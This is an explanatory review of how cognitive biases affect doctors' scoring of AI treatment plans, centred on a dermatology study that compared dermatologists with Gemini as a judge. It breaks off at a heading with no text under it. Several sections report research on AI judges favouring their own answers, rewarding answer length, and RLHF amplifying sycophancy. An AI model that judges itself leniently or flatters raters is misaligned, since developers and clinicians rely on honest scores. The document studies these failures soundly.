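# Cognitive biases in doctors' ratings of AI treatment recommendations

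## How doctors rate AI treatment plans

Developers, researchers and hospitals judge treatment advice from artificial intelligence (AI) largely by asking doctors to score it. The advice comes from language models, programs that write text in answer to a question. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of clinical requests from US physicians at tens of millions a month. But doctors' scores can reflect cognitive bias, a systematic departure from what the available evidence supports. A biased rater may mark down a good plan because it is unfamiliar, or accept a bad one because it reads well.

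### One plan, four ways to score it

Suppose a doctor asks a language model what to do about a 2.0 cm nodule in the upper lobe of a hospital patient's lung, found on a scan for another complaint. The model answers that the nodule may well be cancer and recommends a PET scan (which picks out tissue with high metabolic activity) after discharge, then a biopsy if the scan is positive or repeat imaging if it is not. The nodule comes from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), a randomised trial of AI help for doctors, but the model's answer is invented. If the rater's colleagues would all have gone straight to biopsy, the plan is unconventional, meaning that it departs from what they usually do, whether or not it is correct.

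The simplest rating is one overall number, such as 6 out of 10. It is quick to give, but it doesn't show whether the doctor disliked a delay in the plan, the choice of scan or the writing.

In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), six physicians used a rubric to score AI second opinions on difficult published cases, giving 0 to 3 on each of eight criteria. One criterion covered management (whether the actions were specific, justified and timed) and another covered safety. A fabricated clinical fact in the final report reduced the factual score to zero, however coherent the rest was.

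In a head-to-head comparison, doctors judge only which of two answers is better. Feng and colleagues showed 149 US doctors pairs of answers from four AI systems, with the systems' names hidden, and asked them to compare each pair on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. With this method, doctors don't have to decide what a score of 6 means, but the answer they prefer may still be a bad plan.

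Another measure is acceptance in practice, meaning whether the doctor follows the advice. This is the closest to what matters for patients, but on its own it is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment by Umerenkov and others in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the proposed diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Accepting a machine's advice without enough checking is called automation bias, and discounting advice because a machine gave it is called algorithm aversion.

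### Shortcuts, biases and noise

Doctors need heuristics, mental shortcuts that are often useful but sometimes produce bias. Goh and colleagues describe "management scripts", which help a clinician decide quickly what to do about a familiar problem but usually need adapting to the patient.

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. *Does management reasoning constitute the backbone of the clinical learning environment?* applies this distinction to treatment decisions. Intuition draws on past events and may be enough in straightforward cases, while reflection weighs the context but uses a lot of working memory. Feng and colleagues recorded a median time of 127 seconds per submission, which had to cover two answers and five comparisons, so raters probably rely a good deal on intuition, though that alone does not make their ratings wrong.

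Five biases are plausible suspects when a doctor scores an AI plan:

- Confirmation bias: seeking or weighing evidence so that it favours what one already believes.
- Status quo bias: preferring an option because it is the current one.
- Survivorship bias: drawing conclusions from the cases that remain in view and missing those that dropped out.
- Framing: judging the same content differently because of how someone presents it.
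- Premature closure: settling on an answer before considering the reasonable alternatives.

Noise, unlike bias, is unsystematic scatter in ratings of the same thing. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, define bias as the average error and noise as the variation that remains once the bias is removed. In their hypothetical example, two men with the same chest pain visit the same cardiology clinic, and one is sent home with a diagnosis of muscle strain while the other is referred for an angiogram. Doctors also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In one study they review, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases on two occasions, and at least 10% of the answers changed in 17 of the cases.

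### A model of a rating

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = plan quality + leaning shared by all raters + leaning of the individual rater + noise

The shared leaning is the average rating error across the whole profession, or across whichever group the raters come from. The individual leaning is how much harsher or kinder one doctor's ratings are than that average.

Suppose the PET plan deserves a 7, doctors as a group mark such plans down by half a point, and noise has a standard deviation (SD) of 1.7 points. The noise can include individual leanings, since they also average out across raters. A single doctor's score has a standard error of 1.7, which is its typical distance from the average that all doctors would give. With $n$ independent raters, the standard error of their average score is $1.7/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.54 for ten raters and 0.17 for a hundred.

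But the raters' average converges on 6.5. With ten raters, a 95% interval around that average runs from about 5.4 to 7.6 and includes the true value. With a hundred, the interval narrows to about 6.2 to 6.8, but it is still centered on the wrong number and no longer includes the true value.

A bias that doctors share distorts the ranking of treatment plans only when it affects some plans more than others. If doctors rate every plan half a point too low, the ranking stays the same, and so does the result of a head-to-head comparison. But if they take half a point off only the unconventional plans, a conventional plan can rank above a better unconventional one.

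### Why agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often defend a set of ratings by showing that the raters agree. A common measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the things rated:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between plans}}{\text{variance between plans} + \text{unwanted variance}}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) usually falls between 0 and 1. If plan quality has an SD of 1 point and noise has an SD of 1.7, the ICC for a single rater is $1/(1 + 2.89)$, about 0.26.

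Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, showed that adding the same constant to every rater's bias does not change the ICC. Ten doctors who all score two points too low agree just as well as ten who score correctly. A shared bias against particular plans can be worse, because it can raise the ICC. Suppose every rater takes two points off the unconventional half of the plans, which are no better or worse than the others. The penalty adds 1 to the variance between plans and raises the ICC from 0.26 to $2/4.89$, about 0.41, even though the ratings are less accurate.

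High agreement between graders shows that they applied a rubric consistently, not that the rubric rewards the right plans. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, three graders applied expert-written rubrics to doctors' plans and reached a high kappa of 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce). But Goh and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that nobody had gathered evidence of the rubrics' validity outside the study.

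*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest attempt to separate the sources of doctors' disagreement. It covers 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a given criterion in HealthBench, a large test of medical AI. A physician's general leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the choice of criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% at the level of the individual case. Borgohain and Mariathas equate that remainder with noise. It looks more like an upper limit on noise, since their model has no separate term for the answer under review, and the remainder must therefore include real differences in quality between answers. Still, physicians' individual leanings seem to be small. An analysis of variance among raters can't detect a leaning that all of them share, because a shared leaning doesn't make them disagree.

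### What a biased score does

Doctors' judgement shapes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models, from an early stage. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all. A language model, called an AI judge, then applies these criteria. Bokov and colleagues tied their AI judge to doctors more directly by adjusting its instructions to bring its scores as close as possible to their physicians' scores. If the physicians undervalue unconventional plans, such a judge will tend to undervalue them too, whichever model is being tested.

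A biased score can lead a hospital to buy the wrong product. Doctors in the study by Feng and colleagues preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, to three general-purpose models. Its wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. The margin was 33.8 points among doctors who already had an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 among the rest. Familiarity could explain the gap, or those doctors may have joined because they already valued that kind of answer. OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the raters, and only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted finished. Another study in 2026, with 12 reviewers who scored answers one at a time, found general-purpose models ahead. The two studies used different questions and raters, so nobody yet knows how much of the reversal is due to the rating.

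Training can amplify a small bias in people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how this training affects a bias in the comparisons. They study models' tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, but their first theorem covers any bounded measure of a model's behaviour. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

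Take two equally good plans for the nodule, one conventional and one not, which the model at first writes equally often. Suppose that doctors, out of habit, pick the conventional one 62% of the time. The standard method of fitting a reward model then gives it a reward about 0.5 higher. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model writes the conventional plan 62% of the time, which merely reproduces the doctors' preference. At $\beta = 4$ the figure is 88%. (If the model had hardly ever written the unconventional plan, the shift in percentage points would be small, for there would be little to lose.)

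Evidence that this happens in practice comes mostly from outside medicine. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the rating data. A reward model can also acquire biases that its raters lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that surface features of an answer correlated on average at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with those of people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress among raters could act as a shared bias, which averaging would not remove if it persistently pushed judgements the same way. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured an effect.

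Medical developers also train models directly on rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and *Health-SCORE* (2026) both turn rubric scores into the reward. In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on rubrics that doctors had edited did better on both HealthBench and Arena-Hard-v2, a general test. The edits evidently removed real faults. But doctors also wrote the HealthBench rubrics, so any habit the two groups of doctors share would look like an improvement on that test.

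### Why plans are harder to score than diagnoses

The way to expose a shared leaning is to compare ratings with a reference standard, something outside the ratings such as patient outcomes, trial evidence or an adjudicated correct answer. A diagnosis often has one. The biopsy shows cancer or it does not. Treatment decisions, in the words of Goh and colleagues, "may have no right answers", because they trade one risk against another and depend on who the patient is. Their nodule has at least four defensible plans:

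- immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back;
- a scheduled outpatient biopsy where the health system can be relied on to follow up;
- a PET scan for a patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure;
- repeated imaging for a patient with a limited life expectancy.

Patient outcomes are of limited use in judging a treatment plan. If a patient has a biopsy and does well, nobody learns how she would have done with a scan instead. Dlugos and colleagues say this is a common reason why judgements about treatment go unverified. Bokov and colleagues had a published diagnosis for each of their cases, but chose not to treat it as the full truth about how the patient should be managed.

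One response is to base the standard on written evidence. *GAPS* (2025) objects that rubric writers for tests like HealthBench weight each point without a formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence. It derives its own rubrics from authoritative guidelines, which makes the scoring easier to justify. This may not help unconventional plans much, because guidelines largely describe accepted care and a good plan that is ahead of current guidelines could still lose marks.

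Borgohain and Mariathas found that doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer. Doctors may disagree more when information is missing because each assumes different things about the patient. The low rate for unsettled questions is only partly reassuring, because doctors who share a habit will also agree when the evidence is thin.

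A rater might give the PET plan a 4 because her department always does a biopsy first. She may be right. Usual care often has a track record and the staff know its complications, while a plan that nobody around her has tried has risks that may be missing from its text. Some departures from practice are mistakes, and a doctor who has two minutes and no time to read the trials is right to treat unfamiliarity as a warning. In that case, her 4 is an honest estimate of the plan's quality. But if she would have given the same plan a 7 had it been her department's custom, with the evidence, the risks and the staff's skills unchanged, then the three-point difference is bias. The score alone doesn't show whether a low rating for an unfamiliar plan reflects bias or good judgement.

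## Dermatologists and an AI judge score the same plans

In *Divergent Realities*, Sengupta and Panda (2025) asked ten dermatologists and an AI judge to score the same 60 treatment plans. On average, the dermatologists scored plans by dermatologists higher, while the AI judge scored plans by AI higher. Sengupta and Panda, both dermatologists in Kolkata, suspect that five cognitive biases lowered the doctors' scores for the AI plans. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and the statistical evidence for the reversal in rankings is weaker than they suggest.

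### How the experiment worked

The ten dermatologists practise in India and had up to 15 years of experience after specialist training. They took part unpaid, at the personal invitation of Sengupta and Panda, and they knew the purpose and design of the study. The five cases were deliberately hard and had no single correct answer:

- a 52-year-old man with moderate-to-severe psoriasis and several cardiovascular conditions, who is hesitant about injections;
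- a 29-year-old woman with acne linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, who hopes to conceive soon;
- a 34-year-old woman with severe atopic dermatitis and recent exposure to tuberculosis, whose doctors are considering a biologic drug;
- a frail elderly woman with osteoporosis and bullous pemphigoid, a blistering disease, which a first course of steroids failed to control;
- a 40-year-old woman with brown skin and melasma (dark patches on the skin), whose skin had darkened after an earlier procedure.

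The dermatologists and two OpenAI models each wrote a plan for every case. The models were GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3, which reasons at length before it answers. Newer models have since overtaken both. The models' instructions were to give the dose, route, frequency and duration of every drug, to write only two or three sentences, and not to explain everything.

GPT-4 then rewrote all 60 plans to even out their style and length, with instructions to keep the clinical content, and Sengupta and Panda checked each rewritten plan by hand. For each case, every dermatologist scored the 11 plans by the other participants, in random order and without knowing who wrote them. Each score was a single number from 0 to 10 covering efficacy, safety, patient-centredness, feasibility and overall appropriateness. This gave 450 scores for human plans and 100 for AI plans. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro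 also scored all 60 plans under the same instructions.

### Where the two sets of scores differ

The doctors gave human plans an average of 7.62 and AI plans 7.16. Gemini gave human plans 6.79 and AI plans 7.75.

| Who wrote the plans | Doctors' average | Doctors' rank | Gemini's average | Gemini's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 8.17 | 1 | 6.20 | 11 |
| Doctor B | 7.84 | 2 | 6.86 | 8 |
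| Doctor C | 7.81 | 3 | 7.00 | 6 |
| Doctor D | 7.71 | 4 | 7.12 | 5 |
| Doctor E | 7.43 | 5 | 6.84 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7.38 | 6 | 7.30 | 2 |
| Doctor F | 7.29 | 7 | 6.90 | 7 |
| Doctor G | 7.27 | 8 | 7.22 | 3 |
| Doctor H | 7.25 | 9 | 6.64 | 10 |
| Doctor I | 7.20 | 10 | 7.16 | 4 |
| o3 | 6.97 | 11 | 8.20 | 1 |
| Doctor J | 6.87 | 12 | 6.00 | 12 |

Sengupta and Panda overstate this result by calling it a "near-perfect inversion" of the rankings. GPT-4o outranked five of the ten doctors even when doctors did the scoring, and its average score from Gemini was almost the same as from the doctors. It rose to second place in Gemini's ranking mainly because Gemini scored most of the doctors' plans lower, and it led the best doctor by 0.08 points. The main disagreement was over o3, which Gemini scored 1.23 points higher than the doctors did.

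The rank correlation between the dermatologists' and Gemini's ratings was −0.19 for all 12 participants, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly reversed. For the ten doctors alone it was −0.04, so the two rankings of the human plans were practically unrelated. The colleague whom the dermatologists rated highest came 11th in Gemini's ranking. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each of Gemini's averages rests on only five scores. But a prejudice against AI plans cannot explain their disagreement about plans written by people.

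### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Sengupta and Panda report the same p-value, 0.0313, for the doctors' gap and for Gemini's. Both come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference within each of several pairs and asks how often chance alone would tilt the differences so far to one side. If there is no real effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Five pairs can then produce $2^5 = 32$ equally likely patterns of pluses and minuses, and in only one of them do all five differences point in the predicted direction. The smallest one-sided p-value that five pairs can give is therefore

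$$\frac{1}{2^5} = \frac{1}{32} = 0.03125,$$

which rounds to 0.0313.

The paper does not state what the pairs were, but they were probably the five cases, with the average score for human plans in each case compared with the average for AI plans. Gemini was a single rater, so there was little else to pair in its half of the experiment. Pairing the doctors' scores by rater would give ten pairs, which cannot produce 0.0313 in the exact test. Six pairs could produce it as a two-sided value, but the study has no set of six to pair.

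If the pairs were the cases, the doctors favoured the human plans in all five and Gemini favoured the AI plans in all five. A one-sided test is appropriate only when the researcher has predicted the direction in advance, and here the two tests would have needed opposite predictions. The two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. That is the lowest two-sided value this test can give with five cases, so even a larger gap could not have met the threshold.

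The doctors' gap of 0.46 points was also modest, at 0.26 standard deviations (their scores had a standard deviation of about 1.74). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen score for an AI plan would be higher than one for a human plan about 43% of the time. The highest- and lowest-ranked doctors were 1.30 points apart, nearly three times the gap between human and AI plans.

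Even 0.46 may be too large. Each doctor's average comes from 45 scores, so the average for all human plans should equal the plain average of the ten doctors' averages in the table. That is 7.48, not 7.62. The same calculation gives 7.18 for the AI plans, which reduces the gap to 0.31 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. Gemini's averages match its table, and its gap of 0.96 is about 0.55 standard deviations.

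The best statistical evidence about o3 itself comes from a regression that allowed for differences between raters and between cases. In it, o3's plans scored significantly lower than the doctors' (p = 0.012). But o3 wrote only five plans, and the paper doesn't mention allowing for differences between individual plans. Without that adjustment, the regression treats ten low scores for one bad plan as ten independent pieces of evidence against o3. One bad plan could account for the whole gap. If o3 had matched the doctors' average of 7.48 on four cases, an average of 4.9 on the fifth would have lowered its overall average to 6.97. The doctors' scores for o3 varied more than their scores for GPT-4o (a standard deviation of 1.84 against 1.56), which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't establish it.

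The dermatologists agreed moderately with one another (ICC 0.561). The paper doesn't specify whether this is the reliability of one doctor's scores or of the average of all ten. If it is the average, the ICC for a single doctor is only about 0.11.

### The five biases

Sengupta and Panda suggest that the dermatologists relied on habits from their own practice. They name confirmation bias, status quo bias, survivorship bias, framing and premature closure as possible influences, and cite a 2015 review of bias in medical decisions. They think o3 drew on the latest international literature and proposed treatments that are not yet common in India. In their view, the doctors judged these plans impractical or wrong because they were unfamiliar, while Gemini's scores reflected the evidence supporting them.

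The study measured none of the five biases. Nobody asked the dermatologists why they gave a low score or whether they had ever used the treatment. The dermatologists also did not score two versions of a plan that differed only in how customary they were.

The study did not measure how unconventional o3's plans were either. Sengupta and Panda write that the plans were "potentially involving novel molecules", though they had all 60 plans and could have counted how many involved one. Their hypothesis would gain some support if o3's lowest scores went to its most unusual plans, and would be much less plausible if those scores went to ordinary plans with a wrong dose. Sengupta and Panda promise to release the full plans and the individual scores with the final published version.

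### Other explanations for o3's low scores

The doctors may have been right about what patients can get. Feasibility was one of the five scoring criteria, and a dermatologist who knows that her patients cannot obtain or afford a drug should mark down a plan that depends on it. Sengupta and Panda say they also told the raters to assume no constraints. That is hard to reconcile with a feasibility criterion, and a careful rater could have followed either instruction. Gemini scored under the same rules but has no experience of finding drugs for patients in Kolkata.

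The plans also included little reasoning, so a low score for an unfamiliar one may have been sound caution. The protocol describes no way to abstain, so a dermatologist who could not tell whether a plan deserved a 9 or a 5 still had to enter a number. Sengupta and Panda recommend that AI systems explain their unconventional advice, but their prompt discouraged explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have raised o3's scores.

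Some of o3's plans may also have been bad. The cases involve many risks that a plan could overlook. Some acne drugs cause birth defects, some biologics can reactivate tuberculosis, and long courses of steroids weaken bones. The models had to specify every drug in detail, so a specialist had many chances to spot a mistake. If o3 made one or two serious errors and Gemini missed them, that could explain the averages.

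GPT-4 may have changed the plans' meaning when it rewrote them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models can greatly change the meaning of people's essays when asked to edit them. Sengupta and Panda checked for lost or altered information, but it is easy to miss a shift in emphasis, such as a doctor's tentative suggestion becoming a firm instruction. The doctors and Gemini read the same rewritten text, so the rewriting could explain the reversal only if it affected their scores differently, perhaps through phrasing that raised Gemini's scores but not the doctors'.

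A general dislike of AI advice seems a less likely explanation. The dermatologists knew from the study design that AI had written some of the plans, and they may have tried to guess which, but they would probably have guessed badly. In *The Unreliable Judges*, a 2026 comparison of 71 human experts with six language models as judges of written answers, neither group could reliably tell human answers from AI ones. A general penalty for AI would also make GPT-4o's sixth place hard to explain.

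### Do AI judges agree with clinicians?

Sengupta and Panda call Gemini a "superior AI judge". It does have advantages over ten local doctors, because it has no departmental customs to follow and its training covers far more literature than any dermatologist can read. But Sengupta and Panda did not check whether Gemini's scores track good dermatological care. Gemini was also only one rater, so the experiment could not average out its individual leaning.

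Other studies are encouraging for narrow tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of AI judges. Across the 13 that reported simple agreement with experts, the median was 83% and the range was 66% to 96%. The median kappa was 0.78 across ten studies, and the median correlation with experts' scores was 0.69 across 13. However, only eight of the 134 studies dealt with treatment. The figures also depend on what counts as the expert answer. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

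AI judges and physicians agree less on harder tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as extracting facts from records, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning about diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another only slightly more on the complex tasks (0.57 to 0.73), so part of the shortfall reflects their own disagreement.

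*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight language models as judges on five clinical tasks. On three of the tasks, the best judge agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with one another. On management cases, the closest thing in the study to treatment plans, physicians agreed with one another 95% of the time and the best judge agreed with them 84% of the time, so disagreement among physicians cannot explain the judge's lower agreement.

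Feng and colleagues had three language models repeat their specialists' head-to-head comparisons, using the same questions and answers. They measured how well the models' rankings agreed with the specialists' using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Pooling the models into a jury gave −0.067. These values are coarse because four systems give only six pairs to order. The models generally picked the same winner as the specialists but disagreed about the order of the rest.

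AI judges may also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and four AI judges decided whether each of 50 answers was appropriate, and all four judges accepted more answers than the stricter clinician. But the two clinicians agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47), so how lenient the judges appear depends on which clinician is used as the standard. Gemini was not especially lenient in the dermatology experiment, where its average score over all 60 plans was about half a point below the doctors'.

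Bokov and colleagues cite a multicentre study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. In another study they cite, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. Bokov and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a judge separately on each criterion, because a judge that is good at checking completeness may still be poor at assessing treatment.

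All these comparisons treat clinicians' ratings as the standard, which is a problem when the question is whether clinicians are biased. If clinicians undervalue unconventional plans, a judge without that bias will disagree with them and appear less accurate. Low agreement with clinicians therefore does not show that Gemini was wrong about o3.

*The Unreliable Judges* also reports an experiment that avoids this circularity. The researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions, and the AI judges still gave long answers high scores. That is a mistake whether or not one trusts doctors' ratings. The AI judges' scores also correlated with length and varied vocabulary, while the human experts' scores did not. Length probably explains little of Gemini's preference for o3, because GPT-4 had evened out the plans, but the experiment shows that an AI judge can give high scores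 for reasons unrelated to medicine.

### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

Language models often judge their own answers too kindly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer the 620 real clinical questions that Feng and colleagues had collected. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. A model may rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the researchers compared different judges' ranks for the same answer:

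$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's self-preference is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places and a range of 0.32 (one of the Qwen models) to 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Showing the models' names reduced the average by 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to prevent self-preference.

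Whether GPT-5.6 Terra appeared to favor its own answers depends on the measure. It ranked them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their comparison with physicians, so it remains possible that a model is sometimes right to prefer its own answer.

AI judges can agree well with physicians and still favour their own answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI judges with ten physicians on short exam-style questions. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, close to the 0.709 between a typical physician and the consensus of the other nine. But four of the five models that judged their own answers accepted them more often than judges from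 other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

The same study found that physicians and AI judges handled doubt differently. As the questions got harder, the median share of answers that a physician declined to judge rose from 2.7% to 13.7%. Seven of the nine AI judges declined at most 0.51% of the time overall. Both groups could see a reference answer, which makes the task much easier than scoring an open-ended treatment plan.

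AI judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are exact. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examined answers that had failed criteria a computer program can verify. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed answer if they had written it. Results were mixed on HealthBench, where the criteria leave more room for opinion. Six of the 12 judges were easier on their own answers than on those of unrelated models, and four were harder on their own. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the largest bonus, from a small Gemma model, was almost 11. The HealthBench figures are less certain because the reference was a majority vote of five AI judges.

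Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) caution in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that experimental confounds distort measurements of self-preference. For instance, a strong model's mistakes may be hard for any judge to detect, including the model itself. Pombal and colleagues checked for this on programming problems by grouping the answers by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's self-preference persisted in three of the four groups. Self-preference is probably real, but its size varies greatly from judge to judge.

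None of this applies directly to the dermatology experiment, since Gemini comes from Google and both models that wrote plans come from OpenAI. Gemini might still favour AI writing in general, as the AI judges in *The Unreliable Judges* favoured AI answers. But AI judges do not favour every AI. In the HealthBench data from Pombal and colleagues, three judges from Google's Gemma family marked GPT-5 down by 7.5 to 12.5 points relative to their usual leniency.

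The two companies' models may still give similar answers about medicine. Li and colleagues warn that an AI judge can miss a related model's errors because both lack the same knowledge. Gemini and o3 were probably trained on much of the same literature, so the warning could apply to them too. If that literature supports a new treatment, Gemini would be right to give o3 a higher score for proposing it. But if the literature leaves out something that dermatologists learn from their patients, both models could make the same mistake.

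### One gap and two unknown biases

The reversal cannot tell us which raters were biased. Let $q$ be the true difference in quality between the AI plans and the human plans, positive if the AI plans were better, and let $b$ be each kind of rater's bias in favour of AI plans. Leaving noise aside,

$$-0.46 = q + b_{\text{doctors}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.96 = q + b_{\text{Gemini}}.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $b_{\text{Gemini}} - b_{\text{doctors}} = 1.42$ points, or 1.26 with the averages recalculated from the table. The experiment therefore estimates the difference between the two biases, but not the size of either one. If the AI plans were 0.96 points better, Gemini was unbiased and the doctors undervalued AI plans by 1.42 points. If the human plans were 0.46 points better, the doctors were unbiased and Gemini overvalued AI plans by 1.42 points. If the plans were equally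 good, both were biased, and Gemini's bias was about twice as large.

The result is still a useful warning against evaluating treatment advice with only one kind of rater, because the choice of rater may decide which system scores higher. It is not evidence that o3's plans were better than the dermatologists', or that any of the five biases lowered their scores. Separating the two biases would require an independent estimate of $q$, but Sengupta and Panda deliberately chose cases with no single correct answer.

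## Systematic reviews of bias in medical decisions

Sengupta and Panda cite a single source for all five biases, *Cognitive biases and heuristics in medical decision making* by Blumenthal-Barby and Krieger (2015). It is a systematic review, meaning the reviewers set rules for finding and selecting studies and applied them to the whole literature. This review and several later ones give good reason to think that bias affects doctors' decisions, but they offer much less support for these five biases in particular. Hardly any of the reviewed studies involved doctors scoring someone else's plan.

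### What the cited review covers

Blumenthal-Barby and Krieger searched three databases for studies published between 1980 and 2013 and included 213. Researchers confirmed a bias or heuristic in 145 of them (68%). But only 73 (34%) investigated medical personnel, and the rest were mainly about patients. Most of the 213 studies (164, or 77%) used hypothetical vignettes, written cases in which nobody receives treatment.

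Of the five biases, framing has the most evidence. Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, breaks down the 2015 results by type. Of 72 studies that described the same option either as a gain or as a loss, 28 found an effect, another 28 found one only in a subgroup, and 16 found none. The evidence was more consistent for relative risk bias, which 25 of 29 studies found. People with this bias are more inclined to choose a treatment when its benefit is described in relative terms ("halves deaths") than in absolute terms ("cuts deaths from 2% to 1%"). These totals combine doctors and patients, so they can't show how susceptible doctors are.

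It is doubtful whether the review covers survivorship bias or premature closure. *Biases and Heuristics in Medical Decision-Making*, a 2012 conference poster by the same two researchers, covered the first 129 studies and listed the 17 biases found in them. The list includes confirmation bias, and framing appears as loss aversion and relative risk bias. Status quo bias, survivorship bias and premature closure are missing. The final review has 19 types, so if it kept all 17, it could have added at most two of the missing three. The closest bias on the list to status quo bias is omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or lesser harm caused by acting.

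The vignettes covered by the poster also often left out relevant information. Only 19% of the hypothetical cases in which clinicians recommended a treatment included anything about the patient's preferences, values or goals, and only 22% of those in which patients or clinicians made a treatment decision included costs. A doctor has to fill such gaps with assumptions, and a choice that looks biased may be reasonable given those assumptions. The dermatology cases did include some of the patients' wishes.

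### How common is bias among doctors?

*Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed only studies of physicians. The review searched two databases for studies from 1980 to May 2015 that used vignettes or real encounters, reported an outcome and defined the bias in advance. Twenty studies qualified, covering 6,810 physicians and 19 biases. Every study found that at least one bias or personality trait affected physicians.

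All 20 studies found bias, perhaps partly because some researchers who looked for a bias and found none did not publish. The studies also don't show how common any given bias is, because 85% of them looked for only one or two. Saposnik and colleagues conclude that the true prevalence is unknown.

Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first piece of information, or on a first impression, when later evidence should change the judgment. In the three studies that covered the most biases, the frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%.

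The high figure matches Ogdie, Reilly and colleagues (2012), in *Seen Through Their Eyes*, where 41 residents (doctors in specialist training) reflected on diagnostic errors. Thirty-six out of 41 is 87.8%. The low figure probably comes from Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012), in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, where pathologists diagnosed skin diseases from digital slides. The two studies differed in at least three ways:

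- Selection: the residents wrote about cases that had gone wrong, while the pathologists worked through a fixed set of cases and got many of them right.
- Definition: the residents' study relied on interpreting what they had written. The pathologists' software applied a strict rule. It recorded anchoring bias only if someone entered a hypothesis, then entered new findings, then gave a diagnosis that those findings did not support, and never corrected it.
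- Counting: one study counted people and the other counted cases.

The third difference could account for most of the range. Saposnik and colleagues report that 71 pathologists evaluated 2,230 biopsies, or about 31 each. If every case carries an independent 5.9% chance of anchoring, the probability that a pathologist anchors at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.059)^{31} \approx 0.85.$$

Counting pathologists instead of cases would therefore raise the figure from 5.9% to about 85% without any change in their behaviour. The real figure would be lower if some pathologists anchored much more often than others. Neither percentage can be used to estimate the share of ratings that anchoring distorts in AI evaluation.

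### Do biases lead to errors?

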